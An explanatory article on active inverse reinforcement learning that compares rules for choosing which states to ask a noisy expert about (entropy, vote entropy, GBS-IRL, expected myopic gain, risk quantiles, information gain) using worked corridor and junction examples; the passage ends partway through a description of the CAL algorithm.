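# Active learning of reward functions from a noisy expert: which states to ask about, and how many questions suffice

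## How an agent can infer a goal from an expert's answers

Active inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a software agent is not told its goal and must infer it by asking an expert what to do in situations the agent picks. The agent uses the answers to infer a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions and so defines what the agent should achieve. It then uses that function to plan its own behaviour. Expert time is usually the scarce resource, so research in the field concerns which situations to ask about and how many answers the agent needs to infer the right goal, given that experts make mistakes.

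Active reward learning grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from an expert's actions but traditionally doesn't let the learner choose which actions it sees. According to *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), Kalman posed a closely related problem for control systems in 1964, and Russell introduced IRL in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal and derived three algorithms for finding one. In 2009, Lopes and colleagues let the learner choose its questions. Melo and Lopes (2013) then published GBS-IRL in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To their knowledge, it was the first active IRL algorithm with a proved bound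 on the number of questions.

### States, actions and the value of an action

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set X of states, the situations an agent can be in, a finite set A of actions, and transition probabilities P(y | x, a), the chance that action a in state x leads to state y. A reward function r(x, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps from now count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards from every starting state.

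Single actions have values too. Q(x, a) is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state x now and behaves optimally ever after:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ · Σ P(y | x, a) · max Q(y, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states y, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in y. The optimal actions in x are those with the largest Q(x, a).

A robot can move left or right along a corridor of 17 cells, numbered from left to right. Gap k lies between cells k and k + 1. One of the 16 gaps holds a charging dock, and the robot earns a reward of 1 each time it passes through the dock. Suppose the dock is in gap 12, the robot is in cell 9, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Three moves to the right bring the robot to cell 12, and from the fourth move on it can go back and forth through the dock, earning 1 at every step, so "right" has the value 0.9³/(1 − 0.9) = 7.29. Moving left first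 delays the rewards by two steps, which lowers the value to 0.9⁵/(1 − 0.9), about 5.90. "Right" is therefore the optimal action in cell 9, and a robot that knew the reward function could compute this itself.

In IRL, the robot must infer the goal from the expert's answers. It can move about the corridor and knows what its actions do, but unlike the expert, it does not know which gap holds the dock. In each query, the robot asks the expert, "What would you do in this state?" For cell 9, the expert answers "right".

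The robot has good reason to infer a reward instead of memorising the expert's answers. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reward is generally the most succinct and transferable description of a task, and that an agent which has it can compute a new policy when the environment changes. In the corridor, one number, the position of the dock, replaces 17 instructions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the practical example of self-driving vehicles, which use cost functions inferred from demonstrations to drive in surroundings the demonstrations never covered. Some researchers also want the reward itself, for instance to understand what an animal in a maze is seeking.

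### Keeping a probability for every candidate

An expert's behaviour is usually consistent with more than one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of an expert who keeps returning to one state, where the expert's action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The expert may value the first state, or may value one of the other two and use the first only to get there. Ramachandran and Amir therefore keep a probability distribution over all reward functions instead of looking for a single one. This approach is the Bayesian form of IRL.

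The calculation begins with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before the expert has said anything. A candidate (or hypothesis) is one reward function the agent considers possible, together with the optimal action it prescribes in each state. Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different tasks: a uniform one for complete ignorance, a Gaussian or Laplacian one where most states hardly matter, and one with peaks at high and low rewards where a few states are goals. Next comes the likelihood, the probability that the expert would name action a in state x if a given candidate were the true reward. Bayes' rule then multiplies these together, and the result is the posterior:

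p(r | answers) ∝ p(r) × L(a₁ | x₁, r) × L(a₂ | x₂, r) × … × L(aₜ | xₜ, r)

Multiplying the likelihoods of the expert's answers is valid only if the expert follows the same policy throughout, so that the answers are independent given the reward. An expert who tires, or who starts teaching instead of answering, breaks this assumption.

Published methods differ mostly in the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir made it grow exponentially with the value Q(x, a), so mistakes that lose more value are rarer; such an expert is Boltzmann-rational. Melo and Lopes used a flatter likelihood. In its simplest version, with one optimal action per state, the expert names that action with probability q and each wrong action with probability b, so that q + (|A| − 1)b = 1. The learner assumes values q̂ and b̂ for these probabilities, and multiplies a candidate's weight by q̂ if the candidate prescribes the action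 the expert named and by b̂ otherwise.

In the corridor, the prior might be 1/16 for each gap. If an infallible expert (q = 1, b = 0) says "right" in cell 9, the probability of each of gaps 1 to 8 falls to zero and that of each of the other eight rises to 1/8. The same answer from a fallible expert would only make the first eight less likely.

The agent can choose a policy from the posterior alone. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss over the posterior is the optimal policy for the mean reward. This holds because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. If the posterior is split evenly between gaps 2 and 15, the mean reward is one half in each, and the robot should head for the nearer one, a policy that is not optimal for either candidate alone.

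Calculating the posterior over a continuum of rewards takes a lot of computation, though. Ramachandran and Amir sampled it with a random walk over reward functions. They proved that, with a uniform prior on N states, the walk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps, provided the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They considered this condition harmless because rescaling a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it does change the likelihood, which depends on the product of the reward and the expert's assumed reliability. Shrinking the reward without raising the reliability amounts to assuming an expert who answers closer to random, so the theorem in effect covers the case where the evidence is weak. Melo and Lopes avoid repeated sampling by drawing a finite set of candidate rewards at the start and afterwards adjusting only their weights.

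### Rewards as classifiers

When the set of candidate rewards is finite, the agent can treat finding the reward as a classification problem. Melo and Lopes solve the decision process once for each candidate and record the optimal actions in a function h(x, a), which equals +1 if the candidate makes action a optimal in state x and −1 otherwise. This function can then replace the reward as a classifier, a rule that sorts inputs into classes, with states as the inputs and actions as the classes. The expert's answer is the label of the state in question, so the agent finds the reward by finding the classifier that produces the expert's labels.

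For the corridor every candidate has the same shape. If the dock is in gap g, the label is "right" in cells 1 to g and "left" from cell g + 1 on. Four of the 16 candidates, in five of the cells:

| Dock in | Cell 1 | Cell 5 | Cell 9 | Cell 13 | Cell 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap 2 | right | left | left | left | left |
| gap 6 | right | right | left | left | left |
| gap 10 | right | right | right | left | left |
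| gap 14 | right | right | right | right | left |

Questions about cells 1 and 17 give no information, because all candidates agree there. Cell 9 is the best place to start: eight of the 16 candidates imply "left" and eight imply "right", so either answer, if error-free, removes half of them. If the dock is in gap 12, the learner hears "right" in cell 9, "left" in cell 13, "right" in cell 11 and "right" in cell 12, which rules out every other gap. Four questions always suffice, since 2⁴ = 16. No scheme can guarantee success with fewer, because k two-way answers distinguish at most 2ᵏ cases.

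A learner that asks about the 15 doubtful cells in random order does much worse. It needs labels for both cells beside the dock, and the later of the two comes, on average, at position 2 × 16/3, or about 10.7. If the dock is in gap 1 or gap 16, one of the two neighbours needs no question, and the average is 8. Some of the questions are unnecessary because their answers follow from earlier ones. A mellow learner, which asks any question whose answer is not yet determined, would skip them.

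States that have the same label under every candidate can be treated as one. If the dock could only be in an even-numbered gap, cells 3 and 4 would have the same label under every candidate, so asking about both would be pointless. Melo and Lopes therefore divide the states into such groups and choose among the groups. This keeps the choice of question manageable when the number of states is very large or infinite.

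The translation into classes discards the information in Q(x, a) about how much worse a wrong action is, and keeps only the fact that it is wrong. A classifier with one wrong label counts as the wrong classifier, even if the action it picks is almost as good as the right one.

### What the answers cannot settle

Two rewards that prescribe the same actions in every state produce the same answers to every action query, so no number of these queries can distinguish them. Melo and Lopes therefore keep one of the two and give it their combined prior weight. This leaves open how much the merged rewards can differ.

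Scaling the reward doesn't change what the robot should do. If the reward at the dock is 10 instead of 1, the robot should still approach it from the same cells in the same direction. Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change that also preserves the optimal policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that, for any function Φ of the states, adding γΦ(y) − Φ(x) to the reward for each move from x to y leaves the optimal policy unchanged, where γ is the discount factor. Along any path, the discounted extra rewards cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Suppose Φ is 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. The robot gains 0.9 for entering cell 5 and loses 1 for leaving it one step later, and these cancel because the later loss is discounted to 0.9. The new reward function makes cell 5 look important,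 even though the added rewards have no effect on what the robot should do. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that shaping is the only additive change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

Even adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is best. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL in transport research, notes that a constant shift is harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. In the endless corridor, an extra 1 per step doesn't affect what the robot should do. But if the task ended at the first docking, the same bonus would make the robot avoid the dock, because wandering forever would be worth 10 and docking from the next cell only 2.

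Within one fixed environment, the class of indistinguishable rewards is even wider. For example, a reward of 0 for every move towards gap 12 and −1 for every move away from it, with no reward for docking, yields the same 17 labels as the original. Scaling and shaping cannot turn one into the other, because a wrong move lowers the return by about 1.4 in cell 9 and 1.9 in cell 12 under the dock reward, but by exactly 1 everywhere under the penalty reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how wide this class is. Knowing every optimal action in every state narrows the candidates to the rewards r for which some function Ψ of the states satisfies the following condition: r(x, a) plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(x) when a is optimal and is less than Ψ(x)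 when a is not. The penalty reward meets this condition with Ψ = 0.

Observing how often the expert errs would narrow the class, but not to a single reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, for experts whose choice probabilities depend on the values in a known way, behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to a state-dependent potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour also leaves the reward undetermined on events that never occur under the expert's policy. More data of the same kind cannot resolve the ambiguity, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can do so for these experts.

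This ambiguity doesn't matter for a robot that will work in the same corridor, because every reward in the class leads to the same optimal behaviour. Skalse and colleagues note more generally that ambiguity is harmless when all compatible rewards lead to the same outcome. It matters when the environment changes. Suppose someone opens a passage between cell 1 and cell 17, so that the corridor becomes a ring. From cell 1, the dock in gap 12 is now six moves to the left and twelve to the right. A robot with the dock reward goes left, but a robot with the penalty reward still goes right, because a step to the left in cell 1 incurs a penalty of 1. Shaping is safe here because it preserves the optimal policies under any transition dynamics, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, a reward that fits the old environment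 perfectly can take any expected values for the actions whose effects have changed.

This is a difficulty for IRL because transfer to new environments was a main argument for learning rewards. Action queries identify a class of rewards, or equivalently a set of labels, and a bound on the number of queries applies to finding that class. Some applications need no more than that. Bajgar and colleagues distinguish learning the reward from learning a good policy, and point out that once the agent knows which of two actions is better in a state, further questions about their rewards help only with learning the reward.

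### Why the candidates must be few

Four questions sufficed in the corridor because the robot assumed there was one dock, in one of only 16 places. Without such assumptions, a learner that allows every reward function must also allow every deterministic policy. With |X| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|X| ways to assign one action to each state, and each is optimal under some reward. The penalty construction in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves this by giving a reward of 0 for the chosen actions and −1 for all others. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a similar proof and adds that a deterministic policy can be made the only optimal one.

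For the corridor, that means 2¹⁷ = 131,072 candidates instead of 16. If they are equally likely, the answer "right" in cell 9 removes exactly half of them but gives no information about any other cell, because each other cell is still labelled "left" in half of the remaining candidates and "right" in the other half. Each answer halves the remaining candidates, so with an infallible expert the learner needs exactly 17 questions, one per cell in any order, to determine the policy.

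Melo and Lopes draw the same conclusion for IRL in general. If the agent must consider every possible policy, it cannot generalise across states, and choosing questions actively can bring only a negligible saving. They take this as support for the common practice of choosing rewards from a restricted set. Active learning therefore relies on existing assumptions about the task and cannot make up for missing ones.

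A non-uniform prior is a weaker restriction because it makes some labellings more probable than others without ruling any out. If the prior favours rewards with a single goal, an answer of "right" in cell 9 makes "right" in cell 8 more probable. The learner can then guess well after a few answers, but it still has to ask about every state to be certain.

### When no candidate fits every answer

Restricting the candidates risks leaving out the right one. The problem is separable (or realizable) if some candidate agrees with every answer the expert would give. The learner can then safely delete a candidate the first time it disagrees with the expert. The candidates consistent with all answers so far form the version space, which can only shrink and always contains the true candidate.

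A problem is non-separable when no candidate agrees with every answer, which can happen in two situations. In one, a correct candidate exists but the answers are noisy. For example, the dock is in gap 12 and the expert knows it, but occasionally says "left" in cell 9 by mistake. If the agent deletes candidates at their first disagreement, one such mistake permanently removes the correct candidate. Melo and Lopes use "non-separable" in this sense when they describe GBS-IRL as the first aggressive active learning algorithm for non-separable data with more than two classes. "Aggressive" means that the algorithm asks only the questions it estimates to be most informative. Their analysis assumes that the target is among the candidates, and in their experiments the set of 500 candidate rewards always included the true one.

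In the other situation, no candidate is correct, either because the restricted set omits the true reward or because the expert systematically departs from optimal behaviour. Both have the same effect on the labels. This should be the normal case with human experts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any realistic model of how people's choices follow from their preferences will contain some error. For example, people discount the future differently from the standard model, and many are sensitive to risk, whereas the model assumes they are neutral. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the expert led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the model improved.

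The corridor shows how easily this goes unnoticed. Suppose there are two docks, in gaps 4 and 12, and the expert, who never errs, always points to the nearer one: "right" in cells 1 to 4, "left" in 5 to 8, "right" in 9 to 12 and "left" in the rest. No single dock produces these labels. A learner that assumes one dock and halves the candidates asks about cells 9, 13, 11 and 12, hears the same four answers as before, and settles on gap 12 without meeting a contradiction. Gap 12 is wrong in four of the 17 cells. No candidate does better, and gap 4 does equally well, so the result would count as a success in the agnostic setting, where the learner only has to do about as well as the best candidate. A learner that asked about randomly chosen cells would probably have noticed the problem, because one dock cannot produce both "left" in cell 6 and "right" in cell 10.

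## Rules for choosing which state to ask about next

In the corridor with one dock, choosing a question was easy because each cell had only two possible labels. The learner asked about the cell where the candidates were most evenly split. With three or more actions, an even split is harder to define, and a mistake may matter far more in one state than in another. Researchers have proposed several rules for scoring states, and these can pick different questions given the same evidence.

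Four candidates and three states are enough for the rules to disagree. A delivery robot starts at one of three junctions, each equally likely, makes one turn, and is finished. The correct turn earns 1 at junctions 1 and 2 but 10 at junction 3, and any other turn earns nothing. The expert never errs, and the four candidates have these weights and prescribe these turns:

| Candidate | Weight | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 |
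|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.3 | left | left | left |
| R2 | 0.3 | right | left | right |
| R3 | 0.2 | left | right | left |
| R4 | 0.2 | right | straight | left |

### Measuring disagreement between candidates

The oldest rule comes from Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner asks about the state where the posterior leaves most doubt about the policy. Let π(x, a) be the probability that a candidate's policy takes action a in state x. The learner divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal intervals and computes μₓₐ(k), the posterior probability that π(x, a) lies in interval k. It then picks the state with the highest mean entropy:

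H̄(x) = −(1/|A|) · Σₐ Σₖ μₓₐ(k) log μₓₐ(k)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If each candidate prescribes a single action, π(x, a) is 0 or 1, and the inner sum is the uncertainty about whether a is the best action. At junction 2 the three actions have weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives (0.97 + 0.72 + 0.72)/3 = 0.80 bits. Junctions 1 and 3 score 0.67 and 0.59, so the learner asks about junction 2.

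Lopes and colleagues had the learner find the peak of a quadratic reward on a line of 21 states. It asked about the positions 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, approaching the true peak at 0.15 much as repeated halving would. On a 15 × 15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, the learner needed about a third as many answers to reach the same error as it did with random questions. On a 10 × 10 grid with a separate unknown reward for every state, they found no apparent advantage. This fits the earlier point about restricted candidates, because when rewards are unrelated, an answer in one state gives no information about the others.

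Sampling the posterior takes much more computation than scoring the states. For a grid of 100 states, the random walk over rewards needed about 12,000 samples, and the learner had to solve a decision process for each. Lopes and colleagues also proposed a shortcut that climbs to the most probable reward and samples only around it, which required solving about 70 decision processes. It can miss a second, distant group of plausible rewards.

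Judah and colleagues (2011) proposed a very similar rule in their imitation query-by-committee algorithm (IQBC), which can also take account of "bad states" that the agent should avoid. The candidates form a committee, and the learner asks where their votes are most scattered. As Melo and Lopes give the formula, the score is the vote entropy

VE(x) = −Σₐ (n(x, a)/|H|) · log(n(x, a)/|H|)

where n(x, a) is the number of candidates that make a optimal in x and |H| is the number of candidates. Junction 2, with votes of two, one and one, scores 1.5 bits, against 1 for junction 1 and 0.81 for junction 3. The rule is cheap, since the learner only counts votes, but the formula leaves out the weights. On a fixed committee that is a serious fault, because the expert's answers change the weights and not the counts, and the learner would repeat its first question forever. The committee therefore has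 to change as answers come in, for instance by drawing new members from the posterior.

GBS-IRL uses the weights but looks only at the leading action. Its basic rule picks the state with the lowest

W(p, x) = maxₐ Σₕ p(h) · h(x, a)

where p(h) is a candidate's weight and h(x, a) is +1 or −1, as before. With one optimal action per candidate, W is twice the leading action's weight minus 1. The junctions score 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so here the learner asks about junction 1. (The full algorithm sometimes departs from this rule, for reasons that belong to the proof of its bound.) The learner solves the decision process once per candidate before the first question, and afterwards each choice takes one pass over the candidates for each group of states.

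With only two actions, mean entropy and W always rank the states in the same order, and so does vote entropy if the votes are weighted. With three actions the rankings can differ, because W depends on the leading action's support and ignores how the other candidates divide, which is the useful information at junction 2. Under the GBS rule, the learner starts with junction 1, the worst first question of the three, and always needs two questions to identify the reward. It would need 1.6 on average if it started with junction 2, where the answers "right" and "straight" each identify the reward immediately, and 1.7 if it started with junction 3.

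### Taking the cost of a mistake into account

None of these scores would change if the correct turn at junction 3 earned 1,000. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, object that a wrong action may be catastrophic in one state and harmless in another, and that the agent may never reach some of the states it asks about. Their rule, expected myopic gain (EMG), scores a question by how much the answer should improve the agent's plan:

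EMG(x) = Σₐ P(a | x) · [V(new plan | a) − V(old plan | a)]

P(a | x) is the probability, under the current posterior, that the expert will answer a. The new plan is the best one after that answer, and the learner uses the posterior updated with the answer to value both plans. An answer adds to the formula's value only if it would change what the agent does.

Before any question, the robot's best plan is to turn left everywhere, which is worth (0.5 + 0.6 + 7)/3 = 2.7 on average. An answer at junction 3 raises this to 3.8, one at junction 1 to 3.2, and one at junction 2 only to 2.9. Junction 2 was the best place to ask under the two entropy rules but is the worst under EMG, because the most likely answer there leaves R1 and R2 equally probable, and they differ on the turn where a mistake loses the most reward.

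The rule is slow because the learner must compute a new plan for every possible answer to every question it considers. Ramachandran and Amir's result about the mean reward reduces this work, since the learner needs to plan for only one reward for each possible answer. Even so, Cohn and colleagues found that their implementation took about 200 times as long per question as the 2009 rule, with the value functions computed in advance for both.

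They compared the rules using 2,500 candidate rewards in a "puddle world", a grid of 441 cells with two regions that each attract or repel the agent. Which rule did best depended on the discount factor. At 0.2, where only rewards near the starting cell matter, EMG did clearly better over all five questions, and the 2009 rule did about as well as random choice. At 0.99, the 2009 rule was ahead after four and five questions. At 0.999, EMG led again because its questions concentrated on the region where the agent would settle permanently.

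EMG can do worse than other rules because it picks the best single question, which may not be the best one to start a series with. Suppose the robot knows where to find a dock worth 0.6. A better dock, worth 1, is in one of four equally likely places, and the robot can try only one of them. A question that halves the possibilities raises the value of searching from 0.25 to 0.5. That is less than 0.6, so the robot would still choose the known dock and every such question scores zero, although two of them together would locate the better dock.

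When computing time is short, the 2009 rule can also find better questions than EMG, because it is faster to compute and so can examine more of them. Cohn and colleagues compared the two in a driving simulation with infinitely many states, where they had to draw the possible questions at random. The 2009 rule found better questions when both had less than about three seconds. They also tested a hybrid that ranks 16 random questions with the 2009 rule, then evaluates the highest-ranked ones with EMG until time runs out. The hybrid did at least as well as both rules at every time limit they tried.

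EMG averages over candidates, so a small chance of a very bad outcome may carry little weight. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were concerned with robots in homes, hotels and hospitals, where engineers cannot anticipate every task. Their rule scores a state by a high quantile of the policy loss, the value the agent forgoes by following its current policy from that state instead of the optimal one:

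VaR(x) = the δ-quantile of V*(x) − V^π(x) under the posterior

With δ = 0.9, the score is the smallest loss that the agent stays within with probability at least 0.9. It is 10 at junction 3, where "left" is wrong with probability 0.3, and 1 at the other two. The learner has to evaluate its current policy under each sampled reward, but it doesn't have to plan for hypothetical answers. The choice of δ can change which junction the learner asks about. At δ = 0.65, the score of junction 3 drops to zero, so the learner would ask about one of the other two.

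| Rule | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | First question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy (bits) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | junction 2 |
| Vote entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.81 | junction 2 |
| GBS, lowest W | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | junction 1 |
| Expected myopic gain | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | junction 3 |
| Loss quantile, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 10 | junction 3 |

The quantile rule can choose a less useful question in tasks with several steps, because the loss from a state includes mistakes the agent would make later. Bajgar and colleagues construct an example with two states. In the first, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state, where one action gives 10 and the other −10. The learner doesn't know which action is better in either state. If the discount factor is above 0.8, the first state has the higher quantile, because its loss includes possible bad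 choices in both states. Suppose the factor is 0.9 and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. Its expected loss is then 10.5 (after correcting a slip in their formula). Asking about the first state reduces this only to 9.5, while asking about the second reduces it to 1. Bajgar and colleagues still consider the rule strong, and it did well in their experiments.

### The comparison of 2013

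Melo and Lopes tested GBS-IRL against IQBC and EMG in simulation. In each trial, the learner had 500 randomly generated candidate rewards, always including the true one, and asked 100 questions of an expert who erred with probability 0.1. They averaged results over 200 trials per problem. The prior depended on how sparse each reward was (how few states carried any reward), so some wrong candidates could start with more weight than the true one.

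The first problems were random decision processes with 10 states and either 5 or 10 actions. All three rules learned at similar speed. GBS-IRL was slightly ahead in the share of states where the learned policy was correct, but this made little difference to how well the policy performed the task. EMG took many times as long to compute as the other two. Melo and Lopes dropped it from the remaining tests, so the comparison doesn't cover EMG on larger problems.

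With 50 and 100 states, GBS-IRL and IQBC performed similarly, though IQBC got worse as the number of actions grew. Melo and Lopes attribute this to the vote entropy, which counts disagreement over all the actions, whereas GBS-IRL concentrates on finding one optimal action per state. Attention to the minority actions helped in the junction example, but the goal there was to identify the candidate exactly, which can take questions that do little to improve the policy.

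The last three problems had more structure:

| Problem | States | Actions | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle world | 400 | 4 | reach a corner while avoiding two puddles |
| Trap world | 900 | 4 | cross nine rooms, some of them hard to leave |
| Driver world | 16,875 | 5 | overtake slower cars without crashing |

The two rules again performed about the same. GBS-IRL identified the correct candidate after about 10 questions in the driver world and about 20 in the trap world, though the trap world is smaller. Melo and Lopes suggest that the trap world was harder because its reward is zero everywhere except at the goal. The other candidate rewards were similarly sparse, so many of them probably led to the same actions over large parts of the grid.

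Ten questions were enough for nearly 17,000 states because the difficulty of this problem depends on the candidate rewards, not the number of states. Melo and Lopes's learner had to pick one of 500 candidates. With five possible answers per question, it would need at least four questions to tell them all apart, even if the expert never made mistakes. With 500,000 candidates on the same road, the minimum would be nine. Random candidates are also easier to separate than near-copies of the true reward, because they are likely to differ in many places at once.

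The test does not show how many questions active learning saves, because it did not include a learner that asked at random. It also gave the learner the exact error rate. The simulated expert's errors were independent, and equally likely whether a mistake would lose a lot of reward or almost none. The true reward was always among the candidates, so the results do not show how the learner would perform if every candidate were wrong. The experiments are convincing evidence that the algorithm works under its own assumptions and that GBS-IRL performs nearly as well as IQBC, but they are weak evidence of how many questions a human expert would have to answer.

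### When the expert is indifferent

A learner can be very unsure what the expert will do in a state and still have nothing to learn there. Suppose two actions are exactly equally good and the learner knows it. An expert with no preference between them will pick one at random, so the learner gets no information about the reward, however often it asks.

The difference is easiest to see in the expected information gain, a standard quantity in the design of experiments. For a question about a single state it is

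EIG(x) = H(a | x) − Σᵣ p(r) · H(a | x, r)

The first term is the entropy of the learner's current prediction of the expert's answer. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the learner already knew the reward, so it measures the expert's own randomness. The difference is the information the learner expects to gain about the reward by asking. In the state with two tied actions, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

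A rule that uses only the first term can fail completely. Kweon and colleagues (2023) proposed such a rule, which sums the entropy of the predicted actions along a path. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a 6 × 6 grid with a "jail" cell that the agent cannot leave. All five actions in jail have the same effect, so the expert's choice there is uniformly random, with entropy log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the highest value possible. The learner asked for a demonstration from the jail every time and never learned anything about the rest of the grid.

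The rules of 2009, 2011 and 2013 avoid states where every candidate agrees that two actions tie. In such a state, π(x, a) is ½ under every candidate, so its mean entropy is zero. The vote entropy is also zero, because both actions get every vote, and W in the GBS rule takes its highest value, 1. The rules handle near-ties less well. Suppose half the weight is on candidates where "left" is better by 0.001 and half on candidates where "right" is better by the same amount. All three rules then give the state the score of an even split. But a Boltzmann-rational expert answers almost at random when the difference is so small, and with a reliability coefficient of 1 the answer carries less than a millionth of a bit.

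The model of the expert also changes how the junctions rank. With an infallible expert, the second term is zero and the gains are 1.00, 1.37 and 0.88 bits, so junction 2 is best. With a Boltzmann-rational expert whose coefficient is 1, the gains are about 0.13, 0.15 and 0.88 bits. Because this expert is often wrong about turns worth 1 but almost never about the turn worth 10, junction 3 becomes the best question even when the only goal is to identify the reward.

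Bajgar and colleagues also object that the 2009 rule can select a state because the expert's exact probabilities are uncertain, even when the best action is already known. In their example, one action pays either 5 or 7 and the other pays 1. The learner knows which is better, but the state scores 1 bit, while another state where the best action is in doubt scores 0.86. This example depends on how one reads the rule. Both possible probabilities for the better action exceed 0.999, and the original method would put them in the same interval unless K were about 3,000 or more. If one computes π from optimal policies, as Cohn and colleagues did, the uncertainty disappears.

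### Information about the reward or about the policy

A rule that measures information correctly must still specify what the information should be about. Bajgar and colleagues offer two answers in their 2025 paper on apprenticeship learning. One is Reward-EIG, the expected information gain about the reward itself. A learner using it may ask questions to find out exactly how bad lava is, even after it has learned enough to avoid lava.

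The other rule, PAC-EIG, concerns the errors in the agent's policy. The learner first takes, in each state, the action most likely to be optimal. It then compares this action with each alternative a and records one of three verdicts:

- correct, if a is no better;
- approximately correct, if a is better by less than ε(1 − γ);
- not correct, if a is better by at least that much.

Here ε is the overall loss the user will accept. The learner cannot observe the verdicts, but each sampled reward implies a full set of them. The learner asks the question expected to give the most information about this set. The rule has a bound on the expected number of questions, assuming the expert is Boltzmann-rational.

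PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG can coincide in practice. At the junctions, each of the four candidates implies a different set of verdicts, so learning the verdicts identifies the reward. The same is likely in a large grid, where few pairs of sampled rewards will agree on every verdict. The learner estimates PAC-EIG by grouping samples with identical verdicts, and if every group has one member, the calculation is the same as for Reward-EIG.

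This may explain one of the experimental results. On 10 × 10 grids with only two possible starting cells, plain PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG and the quantile rule of Brown and colleagues. A version that weights each error by how often the agent would visit the state did much better, and its policy had no remaining loss by the 50th question. On 8 × 8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, both information rules roughly matched the quantile rule and beat the other older rules. Each result is an average over 16 random grids, and the learner was given the expert's reliability coefficient. So far, the evidence for considering which states the agent will visit is stronger than the evidence for any particular measure of uncertainty.

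### Asking for a whole trajectory

All the questions so far concerned one state at a time. For a task such as driving, an expert may find it more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to label hundreds of unrelated snapshots. The learner then chooses only the starting state, and the answer is a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that follows. The expected information gain carries over directly:

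EIG(x) = E[log p(τ | r, x) − log p(τ | x)]

The average is over rewards drawn from the posterior and over the trajectories an expert with each reward might produce. The transition probabilities appear in both terms and cancel, so the learner needs only the probabilities of the expert's actions.

Choosing a state this way takes a lot of computation. For every possible starting state, the learner samples a set of rewards, simulates several trajectories for each, and calculates how probable each trajectory is under all the other sampled rewards. Bajgar and colleagues reduced the work by running more simulations for starting states that looked promising or were still poorly estimated. In their random grids, running the same number of simulations for every starting state took about twice as much computation to reach the same result.

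The learner gets more information from a trajectory than from a single action, but a trajectory takes more of the expert's time. In the corridor with the dock in gap 12, an infallible expert who starts in cell 1 walks right to cell 13 and then turns back. The learner can locate the dock from this one trajectory, whereas it needed four separate questions. But the expert has to take 13 actions instead of four, and the learner gains little from most of them.

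The experiments of Bajgar and colleagues show the same trade-off. The learner gained more per query from whole trajectories than from single states. But the trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner gained more from single states when it could ask about 8.8 well-chosen ones for each trajectory. Trajectories are therefore worth asking for only if the expert can produce one with less effort than answering separately about as many states. On the grid with the jail, where nearly all the information was in a few cells, one well-chosen action was almost as good as a whole trajectory.

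## Aggressive and mellow active learning compared

All the rules in the previous section are aggressive, because they search for highly informative questions. A mellow learner, which some authors call "conservative", instead asks about any state whose label it cannot infer from earlier answers. Dasgupta (2011), in *Two faces of active learning*, admits that the distinction is imprecise, and Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces*, add that the meaning of "highly informative" depends on the algorithm.

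The two approaches are easiest to compare when the problem is separable and the expert never errs.

### Asking about anything still in doubt

The standard mellow algorithm is CAL, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who published it in 1994. States arrive one at a time in random order, and the learner decides on the spot whether to ask about each:

1. Look up the label that each candidate in the version space gives the new state.
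2. If all the labels agree, record that label without asking.
3. If they differ, ask the expert, and delete every candidate that gave a different label.

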